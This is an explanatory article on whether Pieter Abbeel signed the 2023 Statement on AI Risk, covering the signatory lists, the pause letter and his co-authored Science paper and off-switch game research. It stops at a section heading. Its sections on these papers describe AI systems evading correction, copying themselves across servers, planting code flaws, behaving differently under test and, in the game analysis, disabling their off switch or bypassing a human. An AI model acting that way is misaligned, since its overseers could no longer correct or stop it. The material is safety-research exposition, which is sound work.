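# Pieter Abbeel and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

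## What did the 2023 Statement on AI Risk say, and what did signing it mean?

Pieter Abbeel is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on robot learning, in which machines pick up physical skills from examples and trial and error instead of hand-written rules. He directs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab and co-directs the university's AI research lab, according to the profile *Pieter Abbeel* by CITRIS, a University of California research institute. He also co-founded Covariant, a start-up that set out to teach robots new and complex skills. The World Economic Forum's *Pieter Abbeel* page still lists him as Covariant's chief scientist, but he joined Amazon in August 2024 and has led its work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) since December 2025, according to the *Pieter Abbeel* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. His name is not in the published copies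 of the list of people who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, though the longest copies may be incomplete.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* (the Statement) on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction here means the death of all humans.

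In a short preamble above the sentence, CAIS gave two reasons for publishing it. CAIS said that people find it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a short text might make this easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take these risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

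That is a stronger condition than many people privately believing the same thing. In a laboratory of fifty researchers, twenty might worry about extinction while each supposes that hardly anyone else does. All twenty would keep quiet, and each would mistake the others' silence for lack of concern. A public list of their names, job titles and employers corrects this mistake, because each of the twenty can see who the others are and knows that the others can see it too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, thought the field was in roughly this state. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted him calling the Statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

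### How the sentence and the list came about

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea for a one-sentence statement. He preferred it to a longer letter because it could draw a broader consensus, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS wrote the statement, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

Hendrycks gave Roose much the same explanation for the statement's brevity. Experts who disagree about which dangers matter, or about what to do, may still share a general concern, and a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. As a simplified example, if each added demand put off one in ten of the people who would otherwise sign, and their objections were independent, only about 4% of the original supporters (0.9 to the power of 30) would remain after thirty demands. Real objections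 cluster, so the true loss would be smaller, but a longer list would still lose supporters.

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication.

Hinton heads the list, followed by Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. Next are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies. The third winner of that Turing Award, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had. The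 list also includes philosophers, climate scientists, former heads of government and the musician Grimes. CAIS sorted the signatories rather loosely into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", placing Amodei in the first group but Altman in the second.

CAIS verified the signatories through email confirmation or personal contact, according to the same press release. A 2024 print of CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* page shows the form for new signatures, with fields for full name, work email address, title and affiliation. People who filled it in received an email to confirm their address. According to a follow-up page, CAIS staff might also contact them to check their identity.

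But confirming an email address did not guarantee that a name would be published. A helper writing for the organisers in the first days said that CAIS published only names above a certain bar, to give the list more authority. The helper also said that some people filled in the form but never answered the email. A published name is therefore good evidence that someone signed, but a missing name is weaker evidence that they did not.

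### What a signatory asserts

The statement is about the work of "mitigating the risk", not the risk itself, and places that work among the world's priorities. Anyone who sincerely endorses it must also accept that there is some chance AI kills everyone, that people can lower that chance, since it makes no sense to prioritise the impossible, and that lowering it deserves the kind of attention that pandemics and nuclear war deserve.

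"Alongside" is the loosest word in the sentence. It groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but a signatory need not think all three are equally likely or equally deadly, or want governments to spend the same amount on each. CAIS was less careful in its press release. The headline says scientists are warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger, and the text describes the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can show only that many informed people hold that view, not that it is correct. The signatories also signed only the sentence, not the press release.

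The 22-word statement is deliberately unspecific. DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, pointed out that it does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, how to mitigate them or who should do it. It also gives no date, so one signatory may expect the danger within a decade and another within two centuries. One may have in mind terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and another a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The statement covers both, although they are different problems with different remedies.

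The Statement doesn't commit its signatories to any particular policy either. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that month that governments should intervene, and Roose reports that he favoured licences for makers of the most advanced models. With two colleagues at OpenAI, he had also proposed an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. The Statement includes none of these proposals, so a signatory could strongly oppose licences and prefer to spend the money on technical research without contradicting it.

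The one-sentence statement contains no promises, so signing it also doesn't commit anyone to change their own work. Three of the first five signatories ran companies that were racing to build more capable systems, and they continued to do so after signing.

### How wide a range of views fits the sentence

Signing the statement takes little pessimism, as a rough calculation of expected loss shows. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. Someone who is 99% confident that humanity will survive AI can therefore sign sincerely if she thinks an expected loss of 80 million lives makes AI a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 8 million lives and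 the case for signing is more debatable.

This arithmetic has well-known weaknesses. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and counting them gives a far larger number. It also won't persuade people who distrust decisions based on small probabilities of enormous losses, especially when nobody knows how to measure the probability. But it shows that someone could sign the statement and still think things will very likely turn out fine.

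The signatories' estimates span most of the range. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, reportedly put the risk at about 2%, an expected loss of 160 million lives. At the other end, in a later interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger called human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, an expected loss of more than 4 billion. Both men signed the same statement, though their estimates differ by a factor of at least 25.

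Someone who thinks there is no risk can't consistently sign the statement, because there would be nothing to mitigate. Neither can someone who thinks AI will kill everyone whatever anybody does.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement but wrote in a blog post of 1 June 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. The headlines of the previous two days had surprised him. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called a very low bar. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements. The October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement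 on AI Risk* still includes his name.

Schneier's case does not show that the sentence is compatible with zero risk, since by his own account he misread it. It does weaken the inference from a person's signature to their beliefs. His misreading was understandable. Most people picture pandemics and nuclear war as catastrophes with survivors, so a reader who focuses on the second half of the sentence is likely to think of catastrophe rather than extinction. The preamble encourages this reading, because CAIS wrote there of people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks" seriously, which is a weaker description than the sentence itself. We don't know how many others signed in Schneier's sense, because CAIS asked for titles and affiliations, not for reasons or probabilities.

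### The pause letter, by contrast

Ten weeks earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had tried the opposite approach. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, calls on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange the pause quickly.

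The letter also proposes that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, so that systems following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It then gives the kind of policy list that Hendrycks wanted to avoid, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute wrote, "Our call is specific," and explained that it did not want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

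The letter is less specific than the Statement about the worst outcome, though. The Statement names extinction but proposes no remedy. The letter's main text mentions propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and loss of control of civilisation, but it does not use the word "extinction", so a person could sign it out of worry about jobs and disinformation alone.

Signing the pause letter therefore meant something different from signing the statement. The letter's signatories asked specific companies to take a specific action by a certain time, and anyone could check in the autumn of 2023 that the companies had not done so. The letter eventually collected far more names than the statement, 31,810 by the institute's count, but Roose noted that few came from the leading AI companies, whose staff would have been asking their own employers to stop.

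Some people signed both, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. More tellingly, Bill Gates, Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed the Statement despite objecting to the letter. Gates declined to sign the letter, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

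## Did Pieter Abbeel sign it, and which roboticists did?

There is no public evidence that Abbeel signed the Statement. His name is not on copies of the signatory list made in May 2023, October 2024 and January 2026, and neither he nor CAIS seems to have said publicly whether he signed. He probably did not, though the record is too incomplete to be certain.

### The copies of the list

The longest copy of the signatory list is the Center for AI Safety's page as archived in October 2024. It has about 690 names, and Abbeel's is not among them.

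Abbeel is also missing from an older copy of the list, dated 31 May 2023, the day after publication. It mirrors a capture of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and has about 375 names. Roose had counted more than 350 the day before, so this copy probably includes nearly every name CAIS had published by then.

The Center for AI Safety's January 2026 page adds little because it omits most signatories. It lists 50 names, the first 49 from the October 2024 list plus Hendrycks.

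Both long copies end in a "Show More" button, which suggests that more names might follow. In a 2024 printout of the Center for AI Safety's page, the visible list stops at Hendrycks, just above the button. The October 2024 text continues for about 500 names after Hendrycks before it reaches the button, so it already includes names that the button hides from an ordinary visitor, and there may be nothing left to show. But a web page can also load a long list in batches, so a last batch could be missing.

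If Abbeel had signed, he would probably have appeared in the first two hundred names, because CAIS put well-known people near the top and he directs a famous robotics laboratory. In October 2024 his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, was sixth, and even Jaime Fernández Fisac, a roboticist who was an assistant professor at the time, was 34th. Late signatories could also be placed near the top. Bill Gates is missing from the May 2023 copy but is eighth in the later one.

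Moshe Vardi of Rice University, one of the best-known logicians in computer science, is one exception. He signed after the May 2023 copy and is fifteenth from the end. A missing last batch could therefore include a prominent professor, though that would be unexpected.

Delay in posting signatures is a weaker explanation. At the launch, a commenter on an online forum complained that CAIS had published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement. A helper replied that some had gone up and that more would follow after checks. This delay is a good reason not to rely on the May 2023 copy alone, but it hardly matters for October 2024, because by then CAIS had had sixteen months to catch up and had added some 300 names.

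CAIS would not have left Abbeel out for lack of standing, since the list includes software engineers and many assistant professors. He could have filled in the form without confirming his email address, but nothing suggests that he did.

The Center for AI Safety's press release does not list Abbeel among the notable signatories, but this is very weak evidence that he didn't sign, because it lists none of the roboticists who did.

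### Why one might expect to find him

The main reason is a later and much longer warning that Abbeel did sign up to, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the Science paper). It has 25 authors, and 15 of them are on the October 2024 list:

- Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Shai Shalev-Shwartz
- Gillian Hadfield, Jeff Clune, Tegan Maharaj, Frank Hutter and Atılım Güneş Baydin
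- Sheila McIlraith, David Krueger, Anca Dragan, Philip Torr and Stuart Russell

Twelve of the 15 were already on the list on 31 May 2023, months before the paper first appeared. Maharaj, Baydin and Torr joined the list later.

The ten authors who are not on the list are Abbeel, Andrew Yao, Trevor Darrell, Yuval Noah Harari, Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao, Ashwin Acharya, Daniel Kahneman, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. Five of the 25 authors gave Berkeley as their affiliation. Of these, Song, Dragan and Russell signed the Statement, but Abbeel and Darrell, who works on computer vision, are not listed.

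All ten put their names to a paper that includes human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI development, so it would be a mistake to read them as dissenters. Acharya had worked at an institute for AI policy, and Brauner and Mindermann are AI safety researchers, so indifference to the danger probably doesn't explain why those three didn't sign. Perhaps nobody asked the ten, or they disliked the wording, or they never got round to signing.

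Abbeel had also worked with several signatories on a safety problem years earlier. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), he and four co-authors studied what happens when a designer leaves something out of a machine's reward function (the rule that scores its behaviour). Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on pavements and lawns, with a penalty for crossing lawns. The designer never thinks about ponds, so the reward function contains no penalty for them. A robot that follows it literally will drive into the first pond on its route.

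In the paper's remedy, the robot treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. It infers which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write that function for the training environment. Many objectives fit, including some in which ponds are terrible, because ponds never came up in training. The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding options that would be very bad under some of these objectives. The experiments suggested that this can reduce harmful side effects. Three of Abbeel's four co-authors on the paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, signed the Statement. The fourth, Smitha Milli, is not on the list.

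Some of Abbeel's former students signed too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was on the list by 31 May 2023. He finished his doctorate under Abbeel in 2016, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, joined the list later. Abbeel and Shankar Sastry co-chaired the committee for Achiam's 2021 thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

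Hadfield-Menell is less clearly Abbeel's student. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, named Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as his advisers. But the title page of his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists Russell and Dragan as co-chairs and Abbeel only as a committee member. It is fair to say that Abbeel helped advise him.

These connections are easy to overrate. The genealogy database lists eleven of Abbeel's doctoral students, of whom only Schulman and Achiam signed. The database is incomplete and omits Chelsea Finn, now a prominent robot-learning researcher at Stanford, who did not sign. The three former students who founded Covariant with Abbeel did not sign either, and no signatory gives Covariant as an employer, so looking only at the company would have wrongly suggested that Abbeel did not sign.

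Of Abbeel's 24 co-authors on the Science paper, 15 signed the Statement, or 62.5%. For a rough estimate, suppose that, before considering the list, the chance that he signed was also 62.5%, and that if he had signed, there was a 95% chance of finding his name in the October 2024 copy. The probability that he signed but his name is missing is then 0.625 × 0.05, or about 0.03, and the probability that he did not sign is 0.375. Given that his name is missing, the chance that he signed is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.375), or about 8%.

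The 95% is a guess. If the copy had only an 80% chance of including him if he had signed, the probability that he signed would rise to 25%, so it would still be more likely that he did not.

### The roboticists who signed

At least eighteen roboticists are on the October 2024 list, less than 3% of the names. CAIS gave job titles but not research fields, so the exact number depends on who counts as a roboticist. For example, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia helped start robot football but is better known for other work in AI, so he is not in the table.

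| Signatory | Institution | Main work | On the list by 31 May 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | robots that work with people | yes |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton | safety guarantees for robots | yes |
| Jean-Claude Latombe | Stanford | motion planning | yes |
| Scott Niekum | UMass Amherst | learning from demonstrations | yes |
| Florian Shkurti | Toronto | robot vision and learning, including underwater | yes |
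| Yoshihiko Nakamura | Tokyo | humanoid robots and models of human movement | yes |
| Tony Prescott | Sheffield | robots modelled on animal brains | yes |
| Cosimo Della Santina | TU Delft | soft robots | yes |
| Alessandro Saffiotti | Örebro | combining AI planning with robots | yes |
| Benjamin Rosman | Witwatersrand | robot learning | yes |
| Takafumi Matsumaru | Waseda | bio-robotics | yes |
| Ronald Arkin | Georgia Tech | robot behaviour and ethics | no |
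| Sven Behnke | Bonn | humanoid and rescue robots | no |
| Abhinav Valada | Freiburg | robot perception and navigation | no |
| Harold Soh | National University of Singapore | trust between people and robots | no |
| Erdem Bıyık | Southern California | learning from human preferences | no |
| Luis Paulo Reis | Porto | teams of robots, robot football | no |
| Mary-Anne Williams | New South Wales | social robots | no |

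Several of them study small-scale versions of problems that also come up in arguments about advanced AI. Fisac works on keeping robots safe while they are still learning. One method is to compute in advance every state from which even the best possible steering could not guarantee that a drone would avoid a crash in the worst plausible wind. The learning software can fly the drone freely outside this region. When the drone reaches the edge, a separate safety controller takes over and steers it away. This works well when engineers can describe both the machine and the disaster in equations, which nobody can yet do for an AI system with access to the internet.

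Niekum and Bıyık work on how a machine can learn what people want. Niekum has robots infer the goal behind a person's demonstrations, so that the robots can do better than a clumsy demonstrator. Bıyık has people choose the better of two robot behaviours, and the robot learns a reward function from many such choices. Chatbot developers train their models in much the same way. Dragan has worked on the reverse problem of how a person can tell what a robot is about to do. For example, a robot arm reaching for one of two cups can swing a little wide so that an onlooker sees early which cup it is going for.

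Of the signatories, Arkin has worked the longest on lethal robots. He proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, software that checks each proposed use of force against the laws of war and blocks any that would violate them. His name is missing from the May 2023 copy of the list, but by 2024 it appeared high on the list.

Other roboticists who signed have spent their careers on problems far from safety. Latombe helped develop a standard method of motion planning, in which a computer picks random positions for a robot, discards those where it would hit something, links the rest into a network and searches it for a route. Nakamura is known for the mathematics of how robots with many joints move. Their signatures show that some roboticists who didn't already work on safety were also concerned about extinction, but how common that concern was in the field is unknown, since nobody surveyed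 the roboticists who didn't sign.

It is also unclear how much a career in robotics helps someone judge the risk of extinction. Roboticists know better than most people how often machines behave in ways their designers didn't intend. They also know how hard it is to get a robot to fold a towel, which might make them less worried about machines taking over. The list doesn't show which of these experiences mattered to those who signed.

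### Prominent roboticists who are absent

Besides Abbeel and Finn, the October 2024 copy also lacks Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Sergey Levine and Ken Goldberg, two of Abbeel's fellow roboticists at Berkeley, are missing too. Their absence alone is no evidence that they disagreed with the Statement. CAIS did not publish a list of the people it approached, so there is no way to tell whether they declined or were never invited.

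Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, said that AI poses many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". The quote is from the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments for journalists. Prescott, who signed the statement, is also at Sheffield, as a professor of cognitive robotics.

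Andrew Ng, who supervised Abbeel's doctorate on robot control at Stanford, is also missing from the list. A week after the launch, he responded with a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), though he wrote that he respected some of the scientists who had signed. Neither Ng's doubts nor Schulman's signature is a good guide to Abbeel's opinion.

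## What has Abbeel put his name to on extreme AI risk?

The best public evidence of Abbeel's position is the *Science* paper. He is the fifth of its 25 authors. They posted it in October 2023, five months after the Statement, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. In 2016, he also co-wrote a theoretical paper on when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

### The argument of the Science paper

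Bengio and colleagues begin with the speed of progress. By their figures, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together these trends would multiply the effective computing power behind a leading model by about ten each year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The authors think we must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within "the current decade or the next", though they don't claim to know where this progress will lead.

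Their main concern is autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world. Someone might give such a system a harmful goal on purpose, or a well-meaning developer might do it by accident. The reward signal in training usually leaves out part of what the developer wants, as with the delivery robot and the pond. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in a new setting.

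A bad goal in an AI system matters much more if people can't correct it. The system might evade correction by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself across servers, as computer worms already do. It might also plant security flaws in the code it writes and use them later to take over banking or communication networks.

People could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. Suppose one bank lets AI approve loans without human checks and halves its costs. Its rivals must follow or lose customers, even if every bank would have preferred to keep the checks. The authors expect governments and armies to face the same pressure.

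They write that this could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Marginalisation would include people surviving but no longer deciding anything important. They give no probability for either outcome and acknowledge that some of the failures they fear had so far appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

### What its authors demand

In their most concrete demand, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, which suggests the field is far from that target, although publications don't measure spending directly. The money would go to problems that bigger models alone don't solve, such as catching false but convincing answers or finding out whether a model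 behaves differently when it is being tested.

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer might later succeed with better instructions or extra training. The authors therefore want developers to carry the burden of proof by making safety cases, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will not cross certain red lines. If developers have to prove safety, inconclusive evidence holds a model back, whereas it would let the model go ahead if a regulator had to prove danger.

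The paper also calls on governments to learn much more about what companies are building. They would require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would have access to a model, including its inner workings, from the start of its development, and could train it further to find out what it can do. Developers would be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

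Governments "must be prepared" to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict the systems' autonomy in key roles and halt their development or deployment. Governments would hold these powers in reserve, whereas the pause letter called on companies to stop at once. The rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so people who disagree about the pace of progress could still support them.

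Until such laws exist, the authors want large AI companies to make "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until outside experts have checked its safeguards.

### How this compares with the Statement

| | The Statement | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | extinction | large-scale loss of life, marginalisation or extinction |
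| How it could happen | not specified | harmful or unintended goals, then loss of control |
| When | not specified | very powerful systems possible this decade or next |
| How much priority | alongside pandemics and nuclear war | at least one-third of AI research budgets |
| Duties for companies | none | safety cases, access for auditors, if-then commitments |
| Powers for governments | none | licensing, limits on autonomy, halting development |

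The paper commits its authors to far more than the Statement commits its signatories. For example, someone who co-wrote it can't consistently oppose all licensing of AI.

The paper commits them to less than the Statement does in one respect, because it does not rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and extinction is only one of the outcomes it covers. Someone who thought marginalisation likely and extinction far-fetched could reasonably put their name to the paper but decline to sign the Statement.

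Journals expect every author to approve the final text, so Abbeel presumably found the paper acceptable as a whole. He is also unlikely to have misread it as Schneier misread the Statement, because the paper explains its claims at length. But its 25 authors call it a "short consensus paper", so it contains what all of them could accept. One may have wanted half of all research budgets to go to safety and another a tenth. Co-authorship is good evidence that Abbeel took loss of control seriously as a possibility, weaker evidence of what he thought about any single demand, and no evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

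### The off-switch game

Abbeel's earlier work on the subject is narrower and more mathematical. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) asked when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Abbeel was then also working at OpenAI.

A machine can resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

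The game has one robot and one human, and the robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

For example, suppose a household robot is about to clear a desk. There is a 60% chance that the papers on it are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 40% chance that they are her only copy of some notes, in which case clearing them is worth −20. She knows which they are, but the robot doesn't.

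| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Papers are notes (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the owner allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Her choice gives the robot information it lacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. They define Δ as the advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives. If the human is rational, Δ is the smaller of the average gain from good actions she allows (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the average harm from bad actions she prevents (0.4 × 20 = 8). Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

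The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5, so Δ is only 1. If it is completely sure, Δ is zero, and the slightest doubt about the owner's judgement makes disabling the switch the better choice. For example, if it expects her to stop a good action by mistake 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and disabling the switch 10. "The Off-Switch Game" therefore recommends building machines that are uncertain about their goals.

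### What the result depends on

Waiting is the robot's best option only if the human chooses reasonably well. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. In the 60% example, waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e* and remains the best option as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. In the 95% example, the limit is just under 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. They give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

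They show that Δ = σ²*r* − |μ|*c* when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, σ² is the variance of its estimate, *r* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ|*c* is what the robot would expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, switched it off, and σ²*r* is what it gains because the human's decision isn't random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

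Designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick a useful action to propose. In the original paper's calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Strengthening its incentive to wait reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the household robot could disable its switch, inspect the papers perfectly and then decide, that would be worth 6. Waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.6, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

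The game also has no penalty for asking. In the 95% example, the robot would do better to act without asking if the time the owner spent on each question were worth more than one point to her.

The human also has to know everything relevant that the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that an AI can then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. Russell co-wrote this paper too.

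Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new system is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes that system.

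If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Her best choice is to refuse if she has the old system, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and to agree if she has the new one, where it would be worth +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to 1.75.

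Skipping the question helps the user here, but she might find it hard to tell this assistant from one that skips questions because it has the wrong goal. There is also no simple fix, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often.

The largest assumption is that the machine is already trying to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make an AI with any goal accept shutdown, describes this as a difficult open problem. Bengio and colleagues also treat shutdown as unsolved in the Science paper, where they list AI systems that exploit weaknesses in their shutdown mechanisms among the problems that need more research. Abbeel co-signed that paper years after he helped to find a partial answer to the shutdown problem.

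### Abbeel's own words

Abbeel does not seem to have given his own view of extinction, loss of control or AI regulation in any published interview or article from 2023 to 2026. He interviews AI and robotics researchers on his podcast, *The Robot Brains*, so he may have discussed these subjects in a recording that nobody has quoted in print.

The Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* featured Abbeel on 15 May 2024, five days before *Science* published the paper. The article's headline, which an editor may have written, translates as "Companies too timid in the face of AI risk disappearing". The warning is about businesses falling behind, not human extinction, and someone could agree with it and still support every demand in the paper.

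### His post at Amazon

Abbeel moved to Amazon three months after the Science paper came out. The company also hired other founders of Covariant and licensed the start-up's robotics models. In December 2025 he took up a language-model post in Amazon's division for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while continuing his robotics work. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can.

He probably still holds the post, although Amazon has since reorganised the division. In July 2026 the company closed its AGI Lab in San Francisco, which had worked on AI agents, and cut other AGI jobs, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*. David Luan, who had led the lab, left in February. Amazon said it would keep developing large models, and there seems to be no report that Abbeel has left. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released a new model, Ergo. The announcement's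 byline is a team, Frontier Model Research, so it doesn't confirm who is in charge.

Several of the Science paper's demands now apply to Abbeel's employer. The one-third share of research budgets applies to major technology companies, and the if-then commitments apply to major AI companies, whether or not their models are the best.

The demands for safety cases and auditor access apply to developers at the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues define the frontier as the few most powerful systems. Amazon may fall just short of that. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Peter DeSantis, the company's AI chief, conceded in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap in a year. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scores 65.4%, against 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,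 though it beats both companies' previous generation. If Amazon reaches the frontier, these demands will apply to it too.

The paper's starting point has dated quickly. In 2024 it described AI systems as having limited autonomy, but Amazon now advertises Ergo as a model that carries out long, multi-step tasks autonomously. Amazon has also published Ergo's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A government can order a company to stop offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a safety case for a model like Ergo is of little use unless it comes before release.

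Amazon's public position only partly overlaps with the paper's. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that companies should release models when they are "ready and safe", but did not call for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The paper also calls for testing before release, but with outsiders checking the results and governments able to stop a model while it is still in development. Two months later Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026). Abbeel and his co-authors asked for both safer foundations and government power to halt development.

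## What did critics say about the Statement, and how do their objections stand now?

On the day the Statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other dangers from AI were as important as extinction and much more urgent. Over the next two weeks, other critics objected that AI was too weak to threaten humanity, or that nobody had explained how it could. Progress in AI since then bears on both these objections, but much less on complaints about the signatories' priorities and motives.

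### AI was too weak

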